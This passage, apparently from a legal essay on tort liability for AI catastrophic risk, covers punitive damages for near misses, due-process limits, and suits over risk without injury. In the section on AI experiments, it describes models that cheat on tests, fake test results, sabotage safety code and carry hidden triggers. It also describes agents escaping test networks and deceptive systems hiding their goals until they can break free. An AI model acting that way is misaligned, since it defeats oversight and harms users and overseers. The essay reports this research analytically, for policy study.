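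| 9 | $900 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 10 | $1 billion | $110 million | Yes |

A court could make containment the cheaper choice for this laboratory with a punitive award just above three times the compensatory damages. That is less than a third of the award needed to charge for the whole tail risk, which is ten times the compensatory damages. If victims could collect $200 billion after a catastrophe, the risk of paying it would already cost the laboratory $20 million a year, and a punitive award equal to the compensatory damages would be enough to bring the total to $40 million.

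These multiples are modest because fires are frequent and expensive in the example. The multiple needed to charge for the whole risk is N divided by CT, so it rises as ordinary injuries become rarer or smaller. If a fire had a 1-in-100 chance each year, the multiple would be 100. In Weil's drug trial it is 200.

### What the Supreme Court allows

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a man learned that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. An Alabama jury set his loss at $4,000, and the state's highest court approved $2 million in punitive damages. According to FindLaw, the US Supreme Court struck the award down 5 to 4 because it was "grossly excessive" in relation to the state's interests in punishment and deterrence. The justices told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award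 compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the state imposes for similar conduct. Hubbard's *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* describes the Court's earlier framework as so flexible that it required little change in the system.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) added numerical guidance. A couple sued their insurer for mishandling a claim against them after a car crash and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. According to Zalma, who writes on insurance law, the Court ruled that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensatory damages will seldom satisfy due process. The Court also suggested that when compensatory damages are substantial, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most a court can award. The plant's owner and workers are seeking $100 million, which is substantial. A one-to-one award would leave the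 laboratory expecting to pay $20 million a year, half the cost of containment. Weil's drug trial patients would be asking for more than twenty times the nine-to-one limit.

The best precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, made a baseless claim to another company's drilling rights to force down the royalties it owed. The other company spent $19,000 on legal costs, and a jury awarded it $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand, though no single opinion had a majority. The main opinion compared the $10 million with the millions the scheme would have cost the victim if it had succeeded. It also repeated a West Virginia court's example of a near miss in Weil's sense, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The jury may still award thousands of dollars in punitive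 damages.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) takes away much of this support. A smoker's widow in Oregon won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jury to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the suit. It added that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* was potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the workers' suit.

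The workers have two answers. First, *Williams* concerned people whom the company had actually injured and who might sue for themselves. A catastrophe that did not happen injured nobody, so the laboratory is in no danger of paying twice. Second, the workers would themselves have been among the victims. If the plant has 1,000 workers and a court values each life at $10 million, the potential harm to the plaintiffs is $10 billion, ten times a $1 billion award. But *Gore* concerns harm that was likely to result, and harm with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening is not likely. Multiplied by that probability, the workers' potential loss is only $1 million.

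*Williams* does let jurors consider the danger to strangers when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was. The laboratory ignored a danger to life, which courts treat as worse than causing a financial loss. A jury could therefore award $300 million out of outrage that the laboratory had risked other people's lives. The same award would be more vulnerable on appeal if the judge had told jurors to use Weil's formula and multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its cost, since the arithmetic would show that they were charging for harm to strangers.

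The comparison with civil penalties also favors the laboratory. California's maximum penalty for violating its AI catastrophe law is $1 million, a thousandth of the amount the formula produces. A legislature could weaken the laboratory's argument by raising the penalty. *Gore* also prevents a state from punishing a company for conduct that was lawful elsewhere and had no effect on the state's own residents, but that rule should matter less if the laboratory made its decision in the state where the plant burned.

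Appellate judges decide whether an award is too large without deferring to the jury, as Zubrzycki (2020) explains. Many state legislatures have also capped punitive damages, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), a business advocacy group. Several states set the general cap at three times compensatory damages, which would leave the laboratory exactly at its break-even point. Nebraska does not allow punitive damages at all.

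### Malice and recklessness

A plaintiff seeking punitive damages must first show more than ordinary carelessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved in the conduct or approved it.

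In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes recklessness as roughly gross negligence, meaning conduct that even a normally unreasonable person would have avoided. He expects that most plaintiffs injured by AI could not prove it. The workers have a better chance if the laboratory's managers read in a memo that spending $40 million would remove $100 million of expected catastrophic loss and then declined to spend the money, though the managers would answer that they doubted the estimate.

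The escapes of 2026 may make such an answer harder. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubted that prosecutors could win a criminal case over an escape, since they would have to prove at least recklessness. But he thought it would now be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated an escape, because escapes have begun to happen. Besides foreseeability, recklessness requires proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead.

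The requirement gives a laboratory another reason not to write down its risks, because a laboratory that never asked its staff for an estimate probably owes no punitive damages. Weil would abolish the requirement for these cases and measure N by what the laboratory knew or should have known, so not asking would no longer reduce what it owes.

The proposal to charge punitive damages for a near miss relies on the economic theory that punitive damages should make up for harms a defendant would otherwise never pay for. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed the theory for defendants who often escape detection. If only one victim in ten sues, she should collect ten times her loss. A company can't pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so the same reasoning seems to apply. But American courts have not adopted the theory in the decades since, and many lawyers think punitive damages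 exist to express society's disapproval. On that view, a company that took reasonable care deserves none, however large the risk.

### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout objects to the proposal on four grounds. The change would be unprecedented and would affect all of tort law. Injuries connected with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the connection case by case, without using all the available information. And unpredictable awards would give companies such an unclear signal that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

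Weil largely concedes that the change would be broad. He told AXRP that it would be odd for courts to drop the recklessness requirement only for AI. He thinks the effect elsewhere might be small, because regulation already displaces tort suits in many of the industries that could cause a catastrophe. But that answers only part of the objection, because the change would also reach industries that don't threaten catastrophe. If a court allowed punitive damages for ordinary negligence in an AI case, people suing car makers and hospitals would soon ask for them too. A legislature could avoid this by writing a rule for AI alone, and Weil expects that legislation will be needed. A statute would also give companies advance notice, which is part of what due process requires, though it could not overrule *Williams*.

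He replies that the scheme can work with few connected injuries. It requires companies to expect that a near miss would probably come before a catastrophe and that they would have to pay for it. In principle, they might then be careful enough that no near miss ever happened. His answer depends on whether ordinary AI failures share causes with catastrophic ones, which is an empirical question.

Weil's point that regulators also need estimates applies to Trout's fee. Weil adds that jurors need not be accurate as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

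The constitutional limit would stop juries' errors from averaging out. Suppose that juries are equally likely to award the fire victims five or fifteen times their compensatory damages, for a correct average of ten. If appellate courts reduce every award above nine times compensatory damages to that limit, the average falls to seven, and the laboratory expects to pay $70 million a year for the catastrophe instead of $100 million. The limit lowers high awards without raising low ones, so the more the juries' estimates vary, the further the expected charge falls below the risk.

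Weil also says that jurors are better placed than regulators because they see how a system failed. But N is what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system, so the jury may not raise the number merely because something went wrong. He reconciles these positions by saying that the failure can reveal what the developer knew or should have known. That is true of failures the developer should have tested for, but in other cases the jury's advantage is smaller than he suggests.

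The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a scheme he called foom liability. The court would go through a checklist of ways an AI system might be dangerous and increase the punitive damages by a fixed rule for each item that applied. Weil finds the rule arbitrary because it gives every item the same weight and many of them are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula that used quantities a jury could estimate, and a legislature could require juries to follow it.

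Weil's proposed compulsory insurance would make the signal clearer, because a developer could see from the premium what its choices cost. It would also bring his scheme closer to Trout's, since the developer would pay part of the charge in advance. But a private insurer would set the price, if one would offer enough cover.

### Removing the warning instead of the danger

A charge that arises only after a small accident gives the company a reason to prevent small accidents, whether or not that makes a catastrophe less likely. Weil designed the formula to reduce this problem. Suppose the laboratory installs something that stops half of the fires but doesn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe. CT falls to $5 million, so the formula doubles the punitive award to $2 billion. The laboratory has half as many fires and pays twice as much for each, so its expected punitive damages remain $100 million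 a year.

The protection fails if the company can prevent every small accident. Suppose that $15 million a year would stop all fires and a separate $25 million would stop catastrophes. A laboratory that bought neither would expect $110 million in liability, all of which it could avoid by spending $15 million on fires. It would then have no financial reason to spend the other $25 million. Without punitive damages, it would not have bought the fire measures, because they cost more than the $10 million they save. The charge would therefore prevent the fires that might have warned people about the danger of catastrophe, without reducing that danger.

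A limit on the ratio makes the problem much worse. If courts never award more than nine times the compensatory damages, the formula cannot raise the award as fires become rarer. Cutting the chance of a fire from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would then reduce the expected punitive damages from $90 million a year to $9 million, even if the danger of catastrophe stayed the same. A company could also settle quietly with the victims. It would still pay, because the settlement would probably reflect the punitive damages they might have won, but nobody else would learn of the near miss.

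Weil told AXRP that he worries companies could eliminate the compensable cases without solving the larger problem, though he does not think this is the most likely outcome. A company that changes one thing about a system to prevent small accidents cannot be sure that the next version will avoid them.

### The limits Weil added later

Punitive damages also fail when the company cannot pay them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* ties this limit to the ratio of warning shots to catastrophes. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can charge for a harm up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can pay or insure, but with ten they can charge for only ten times that sum. The laboratory's fires are 1,000 times as likely as its catastrophe, so the $1 billion award is well within the company's $200 billion value.

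An extinction risk is harder to charge for. Weil points out that if courts valued deaths as most wrongful death laws do, they would value a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to claim a loss. He would instead value each life at something like the $10 million that American regulators use. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would then have an expected cost of $80 billion, not counting anyone not yet born. If the near miss had a 1-in-10 chance of happening, the award would have to be ten times that, or $800 billion, which is four times what the laboratory is worth.

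By mid-2025, Weil had made the condition more precise in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a largest payable award of $1 trillion. A near miss must then have at least a 1-in-100 chance of happening for the company to bear the full $10 billion expected loss. A smaller charge may be enough if the safeguards are cheap, as in the laboratory's case.

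In the same interview, Weil gave a regulator a larger role. It would set the insurance each developer must carry and would have to license any developer that had it. But the regulator could ask a court to block a system if warnings were too unlikely, or if the risk was so large that even the expected loss was uninsurable. Weil's example is a system with a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction. This partly answers the criticism that he relies too heavily on lawsuits, though he doubted that the power to seek such a block would be politically easy to obtain. Ramakrishnan went further in June 2026, calling for officials or neutral outside experts with the power to investigate and reduce the risks of frontier AI before anything goes wrong.

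Weil also separated accidents from misuse, and he now treats a system that goes wrong by itself as the central case for punitive damages. If a criminal uses the system to make a pathogen that sickens a few people but does not spread, Weil would first ask whether the developer had skipped a reasonable safeguard or whether releasing the system had done more harm than good. If either was true, and the incident was a near miss for an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages as well.

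Weil has helped draft bills in Rhode Island and New York that cover less than the full scheme. As the interviewer describes them, they would make the developer strictly liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, if no user or intermediary intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. Under such a law, the plant workers could recover for the fire without proving breach. The laboratory would still expect to pay only $10 million a year unless the jury also awarded punitive damages.

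## Whether ordinary AI failures share causes with catastrophic ones

Counting a catastrophe toward breach makes sense only if the missing safeguard would have both reduced the risk of that catastrophe and prevented the plaintiff's injury. Weil's charge for near misses relies on the same connection. The connection is perfect in the running example, where spending $40 million removes both dangers.

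Suppose instead that containment still stops every fire but removes only a tenth of the catastrophic risk, because most ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe do not begin with an escape from a test. Containment then prevents $10 million a year in expected losses from catastrophes and $10 million from fires. The $20 million total is half the cost of containment. Even if the court counts every foreseeable risk, as Porat would, the laboratory is not in breach and the workers recover nothing.

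| Share of the catastrophic risk that containment removes | Expected loss removed per year, including fires | Breach if containment costs $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| All | $110 million | Yes |
| Half | $60 million | Yes |
| 30% | $40 million | No, it breaks even |
| A tenth | $20 million | No |

Punitive damages would err in the opposite direction. Fire is the only ordinary injury in the example, so Weil's weighting rule would not shrink the award, and the laboratory would still expect to pay $110 million a year if it skipped containment. It would therefore spend $40 million on containment to remove $20 million of expected loss. Once the fires stopped, it would pay nothing for the remaining $90 million of catastrophic risk.

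### Heinrich's triangle

Safety specialists have argued for almost a century about whether small accidents share causes with large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied accidents at around 1,500 organizations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. He also thought that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes, so a company that dealt with the small ones would prevent the large ones too.

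The ratio could be right even if the claim about causes were wrong. An office might have 300 paper cuts for every serious fall, but preventing the cuts would not prevent the falls. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the criticism. Heinrich's data no longer exist, so nobody can check his figures. A study of healthcare found no fixed ratio. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that severe accidents often happen without smaller ones to give warning. Studies comparing the causes of minor and severe accidents have found conflicting results.

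Yorio and Moore then ran their own test on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, asking whether a mine with more accidents in one year was more likely to have a death the next. Each additional event that injured nobody was associated with an 8 percent higher chance of a death. After they adjusted for hours worked and other accidents, the figure fell to 2 percent but remained statistically significant. Each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with a 37 percent higher chance after the same adjustments. Injuries that led only to lost workdays, and less serious injuries, no longer predicted deaths.

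Mine reporting rules may explain why events that hurt nobody predict deaths better than injuries that keep someone off work. An event without an injury gets into the data only if it is something like a gas ignition, a roof fall, a failed hoist or a fire that burns for more than half an hour. These are failures of the equipment and procedures that keep miners alive, whereas a worker can miss a week with a sprained back even in a well-run mine.

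The study is weaker support for Heinrich's claim about causes. A badly managed mine may have more accidents of every kind. Bad management would then be a shared cause, but a plaintiff has to name a particular precaution, and better roof supports do not prevent gas ignitions. Nearly all the fatal years in the data also involved only one death, so the study provides little evidence about disasters.

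### The refinery with improving injury rates

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had used injury rates as its main measure of process safety and took their improvement as a sign that it had the danger of a major accident under control. The panel concluded that the rates "were not predictive of process safety performance".

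The panel's report is evidence about how BP measured danger, but not about why the refinery blew up, which the panel did not investigate. The panel believed that most accidents of both sorts come from weak safety systems, which is close to Heinrich's view. But it also believed that a company can have a good system for preventing falls and a poor one for preventing explosions.

BP had more useful warnings from earlier process accidents, including those at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. The panel wrote that BP could have identified many of the weaknesses from these accidents. But it thought past accidents were a limited guide, because they are rare and often have unrelated causes. It wanted BP also to track conditions that come before accidents, such as how much equipment was overdue for inspection.

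A court could draw a similar line. If a refinery worker falls down a stairway without railings, the danger of an explosion should not count toward breach, because railings would not reduce it. If a corroded pipe leaks and burns a worker at the same refinery, that worker can fairly ask the jury to consider the danger of an explosion, because the inspection that would have found the corrosion might also have prevented one.

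### Near misses in the air

Aviation has stronger evidence that a near miss and a disaster can share a cause. According to a National Academies report on aircraft certification, accidents are chains of events, and many incidents differ from accidents only in their consequences. The January 29, 2025, collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft, fits that description.

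The helicopter route ran beneath the path of airliners approaching one of the runways. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports that between January 2018 and February 2025 helicopters on two local routes came within 1,000 feet of an airplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The crash happened in one of the areas where these encounters clustered. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB faults the Federal Aviation Administration for not acting in time on data about repeated close encounters.

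Moving the route would have reduced both the close encounters and the chance of a collision. The laboratory's workers need to prove the same kind of connection, but it is easier to see after a crash. The encounters also clustered north and south of the airport, where no collision followed. Because nobody was hurt in them, even hundreds of close encounters might never have reached a court.

Other aviation data suggest the opposite. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the largest American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. Airlines with more nonfatal incidents and accidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was weak for minor incidents (−0.10) and somewhat stronger for serious accidents (−0.34). They also noted that the rate of reported incidents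 and accidents doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

These figures are a reason not to treat a company's total number of small failures as a measure of its catastrophic risk. The Washington encounters were informative because they involved the same hazard in the same place. The figures do not prove that near misses are harmless, however. There were only a handful of large airlines and very few fatal crashes, and Barnett and Wang thought that chance could explain the differences in death rates among the main airlines. A careful airline may also report more incidents.

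Companies also have to recognize a near miss before they can learn from it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found, using data from 1990 to 2007, that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. A lawsuit could make a company study a failure it would otherwise have dismissed as luck.

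### What experiments on AI models have found

The most relevant AI experiments test whether a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way also misbehaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions.

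The result depended on what the training implied about the assistant's intentions. The same code did not produce the broader misbehavior when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave harmful answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen no sign of the problem.

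*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result in training closer to what companies do. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant for safety research.

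A customer whose software fails because a coding agent faked its test results might name better protection against cheating during training as the untaken precaution. These experiments support her claim that it would also have reduced a broader danger. But the researchers deliberately created the conditions for the misbehavior, and nobody has measured the share by which such a precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The table at the start of this section depends on that share.

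The Anthropic experiments also show that ordinary failures and more dangerous ones do not always occur together. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A company could therefore remove the failures its customers see without removing the more dangerous ones. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the broader misbehavior disappeared. A company that did this might have many small failures but a lower risk of catastrophe.

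Escapes from tests raise a different problem because they have two causes. An agent that gets out, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face, needs a gap in the network and must also try to go through it. Closing the gap prevents similar escapes but does not change an agent that ignores limits, and companies deliberately give many agents internet access after testing. If several escapes happened only because engineers set up networks badly, containment would reduce the risk of catastrophes that begin in a test but do little about the rest. An investigator who asks only how an agent got out will not learn whether the agent tends to ignore limits.

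### Which catastrophes would give a warning

The table sorts four ways an AI system might cause a catastrophe according to whether smaller injuries are likely to come first. The sorting is a judgment, since none of these catastrophes has happened.

| How the catastrophe happens | Are smaller injuries likely first? | What they might look like |
|---|---|---|
| A careless or over-eager agent does enormous damage while carrying out a task | Yes | Deleted files, or a break-in at another company |
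| Criminals use a model with weak filters for a large attack | Probably | Fraud, hacking or a single poisoning |
| A system behaves well until it can escape human control | Perhaps not | Minor deceptions that it fails to hide |
| One user makes a pathogen that spreads | Perhaps not | A failed attempt that someone traces to the model |

The argument for counting catastrophic risks in ordinary injury suits is strongest for AI agents that exceed their instructions. An agent that does this on a large task will probably do it on small ones too, and companies run far more small tasks. The same safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can access without a person's approval, would apply to both kinds of task.

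Weak filters are less clearly a shared cause because a developer may use different filters for different crimes. Improving a fraud filter does not make it harder to get advice on pathogens. A person sickened with a controlled toxin can argue more convincingly than a fraud victim that the missing filter would also have guarded against a mass attack. But the first successful attempt to make a contagious pathogen could itself be the catastrophe, and there may be no earlier failure.

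Weil's article in Noema contrasts an AI system that reveals its harmful goals early, so that people can reprogram it or shut it down, with one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free. If a deceptive system of the second kind hid its goals well enough, it would injure nobody in the meantime, so no court would hear a case about it.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability handles such risks badly. He added in an online comment that his approach "wouldn't work very well" if decision-makers expect warnings to be rare. Managers who are sure their system will either behave perfectly or escape completely expect no punitive damages, even if a near miss would in fact have come first. Weil also wrote that he knew of no politically viable policy that would do much about such risks.

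Counting the catastrophe toward breach has the same limit. If the most dangerous systems hide their faults, the suits that reach court will be over other failures, such as a badly sealed network or a missing confirmation step. A plaintiff in such a suit could still show the jury that the developer was running a terrible risk, but she would have a harder time showing that the safeguard she names would have removed much of it.

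## Suing over risk when no injury has followed

If people could sue careless developers for putting them at risk, courts could hear cases about AI systems that give no warning before a catastrophe. Negligence law does not allow such suits directly because it requires damage, but courts have made several exceptions, and some scholars want to drop the requirement altogether.

### The damage requirement and the ways around it

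Negligence law has always required an injury. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, trace the requirement to English cases of the early 1800s, and American courts still enforce it. In a 2008 Oregon case, a smoker argued that a tobacco company's carelessness had raised her chance of getting lung cancer. The state's highest court ruled against her because a threat of future illness was not yet an injury. Under the same rule, a speeding driver owes no damages to pedestrians he narrowly misses.

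Courts that want to help an uninjured plaintiff usually look for another loss the danger has already caused, most commonly fear. A few states compensate fear only if the plaintiff also suffered a physical impact. More states ask whether the plaintiff was in immediate physical danger, which lawyers call the zone of danger. Most also require the distress to be serious or to produce physical symptoms.

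The Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Quill v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1985) is the best-known airline example. In April 1979, a TWA jet cruising at 39,000 feet went into a tailspin and fell for 40 seconds at just below the speed of sound. Petersen's *Quill v. Trans World Airlines* describes a passenger, Dean Abrahamson, who could not lift his arms to reach his oxygen mask. The pilots recovered control and landed. A jury put 70 percent of the fault on TWA and 30 percent on Boeing. The court let Abrahamson recover for his distress because the experience was terrifying enough to show that his claim was genuine and he had definite physical symptoms. Lexplug's *Quinn v. Turner* describes a 1987 Arizona case that applied the same rule, in which a car crashed a foot or two from a three-year-old boy without touching him.

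An AI near miss could fit this rule. Suppose an escaped agent opened the valves at the plant and the workers fled before somebody closed them. Workers who developed symptoms would have a claim even though nothing burned, and the court would again have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe counted toward breach. People who read about the escape the next day would have no claim, because they were never in immediate danger.

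The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) shows how firmly courts apply that rule. Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, worked for three years in clouds of asbestos dust. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at between 1 and 5 percent, and the railroad admitted negligence. Because he had no symptoms, the Court ruled that he could not recover damages for fear of cancer under the federal law on railroad injuries until symptoms appeared. Even the lower estimate of his risk was a hundred times the 1-in-10,000 chance in the running example.

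Buckley also asked for the cost of regular medical checkups, and the Court refused to award a lump sum for them. It worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims. State courts disagree about whether to allow claims for this kind of medical monitoring. California and New Jersey allow them in some circumstances, but Oregon does not. A defense law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that New York's highest court treats physical injury as a "fundamental" requirement.

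The difficulty, according to Geistfeld (2024), is that a checkup bill is a purely economic loss. Opponents add that money paid to healthy people may leave less for the sick. Geistfeld, in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, answers that preventing a bodily injury is better than paying for it afterwards. This argument is strong when a scan can catch a tumor early, but no scan can protect someone from a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't. The nearest equivalent in AI cases is a company that pays engineers to check whether an escaped agent got into its computers, and if they find nothing, the company is in Buckley's position.

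Maryland's courts have come closest to weighing the risk of a catastrophe when no one has been injured. In 2007 the state's highest court allowed a suit by car owners who wanted General Motors to pay to strengthen seats that might collapse in a crash, though none of them had been hurt. Maryland makes this exception to the economic loss rule when a defect creates a substantial risk of death or injury, and its courts accept a lower probability when the defect threatens many deaths. But the plaintiffs can recover only the cost of the repair, and the people living near a laboratory do not own the network that needs repairing.

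### Federal and state courts

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent false reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages, because a risk that never materialized is not by itself a concrete injury. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home a little ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

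That rule does not bind state courts, which set their own requirements for standing. A state legislature can also create a right to sue without injury. Illinois' highest court held in 2019 that people whose fingerprints a company had collected without proper consent could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without proving further harm. But the AI catastrophe laws create no such right, and a negligence plaintiff still has to prove damage. TransUnion therefore affects where people can sue over a risk more than whether they can win.

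### The proposal to abolish the requirement

Adar and Perry would make it a tort to expose someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, whether or not an injury follows. They first argue that current law contradicts itself. Courts say that a careless person breaches a duty owed to the plaintiff, and a breach of duty is a wrong, yet they give no remedy until an injury follows. In other branches of law, by contrast, a trespasser is liable even if he damages nothing, and so is a person who breaks a contract without causing a loss.

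Their second argument is that running an unreasonable risk is unfair, because the person who does it takes more freedom than he is entitled to and leaves others with less safety than they deserve, even if they never find out. Adar and Perry agree that a passerby whose nose is broken by a falling roof tile has a claim that the other passersby lack, but they think the others have also been wronged.

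The third argument is that, on the usual economic view, liability is meant to make people take worthwhile precautions before an accident, so there is no reason to wait for one. Waiting is especially bad when the defendant, like the laboratory, could not pay for the accident.

An economic objection is that a defendant might pay twice, once for the risk and again for the injury. Adar and Perry reply that this does little harm under a negligence rule, because a careful defendant pays nothing either time. They concede that it matters if courts make mistakes. Suppose a company expects courts to mistakenly find it careless for omitting a $150 precaution that would prevent a $100 loss. It would still omit the precaution if it expected to pay $100, but if it expected to pay $200, it would waste $150 on the precaution. To avoid this, they suggest letting each person sue for either the risk or the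 injury, but not both.

They suggest that a court could issue an injunction ordering the defendant to take the precaution, award a token sum, or award punitive damages if the conduct was outrageous. It could also order disgorgement, meaning the defendant hands over the money it saved by being careless, or award risk-based damages, equal to the probability of the harm times its size. They prefer injunctions when many people face the same risk, because one order protects everyone.

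### The case for waiting for an injury

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, defend the injury requirement. Criminal law punishes attempts, but they argue that tort law has no equivalent, because it exists to let injured people seek redress from those who injured them. On their account, negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure someone, and a person who injures nobody has not violated it. If they are right, the contradiction that Adar and Perry describe disappears. Adar and Perry answer that the law has never required people to avoid all injuries, only to keep risks reasonable.

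Goldberg and Zipursky also worry about freedom, because people make small careless mistakes all day and life would become oppressive if each one could lead to a lawsuit. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of reasonable care already allows for this, since nobody is free to be careless. Their reply leaves out the burden on careful people. A driver who did nothing wrong would still have to hire a lawyer if a nervous pedestrian sued him, and without an accident there would be little evidence of who was right.

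The two sides are closer when the danger is serious. Goldberg and Zipursky would allow some claims for fear, which they compare to the old tort of assault. They also think a court can order a defendant to fund medical monitoring, to prevent harm rather than compensate for it.

Philosophers have debated whether a risk is itself a harm, which might satisfy the damage requirement without any reform. Claire Finkelstein argues that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one makes them worse off. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, the people who might have used the path have lost a safe option.

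Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, disagrees. In his example, Beth points a revolver at Adam, believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, and pulls the trigger. Adam knows nothing about it, and the bullet is a blank. Beth wrongs him, but the 1-in-6 chance exists only in her mind, and her belief cannot make his life go worse. Rowe then imagines a machine that draws numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. Someone who could foresee that 13 would not come up would pay nothing to switch the machine off on Adam's behalf. Rowe takes this to suggest that the chance itself does Adam no harm.

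The objection seems strong against treating the laboratory's risk as damage, since the 1-in-10,000 figure is an engineer's estimate. It is less persuasive as an account of what people lose, because nobody has Rowe's foresight and most people would pay something to remove a real danger. It does not weaken Adar and Perry's position, because they also reject the idea that risk is harm, and Rowe agrees with them that imposing a risk can be wrong when no harm results.

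### A city exposed to a 1-in-10,000 chance

Suppose the laboratory's catastrophe would kill all 100,000 people in a nearby city. At $10 million a life, the loss is $1 trillion, as in the running example. A year without containment exposes each resident to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, so risk-based damages would be $1,000 per resident. The table assumes that victims could collect nothing after a catastrophe and that the laboratory also expects to pay $10 million a year for fires.

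| Remedy | Each plaintiff receives | Laboratory pays per year, besides fires | Is containment worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token damages of $1, everyone sues | $1 | $100,000 | No |
| Risk-based damages, 5,000 people sue | $1,000 | $5 million | No |
| Risk-based damages, 30,000 people sue | $1,000 | $30 million | It breaks even |
| Risk-based damages, everyone sues | $1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
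| Disgorgement, everyone sues | $400 | $40 million | Yes |

Almost nobody would sue alone for $1,000, because proving the probability of an AI catastrophe would cost far more, so the residents would need a class action. The laboratory could probably move a case that large to federal court, but a judge who found that the residents lacked standing would have to send it back to state court. Many residents would also never learn of the danger, because they would have no injury to alert them. Adar and Perry count on this to keep the number of suits manageable, but too few people may then sue to make the laboratory change its budget.

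With disgorgement, unlike risk-based damages, the court could set the award without knowing the exact probability of harm, because the laboratory's accounts show that it saved $40 million. The court would still need a rough estimate of that probability to find a breach.

Each year without containment creates a new risk, so the residents could sue every year. Under the rule of one suit for each risk, a resident who collected $1,000 would give up any claim for that year's catastrophe. If the laboratory is worth $200 billion, its victims could collect at most 20% of their losses, or $2 million each, so with a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the claim she gave up would be worth at most $200. Residents would therefore have the most reason to sue early when the company would be least able to pay for a catastrophe, which is also when early suits do the most good.

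If a risk falls on everyone on Earth, eight billion claims of $1,000 come to $8 trillion a year, or 40 times what the laboratory is worth. The first plaintiffs to reach court would take everything the laboratory has, and the workers burned in an ordinary fire might get nothing.

### Injunctions

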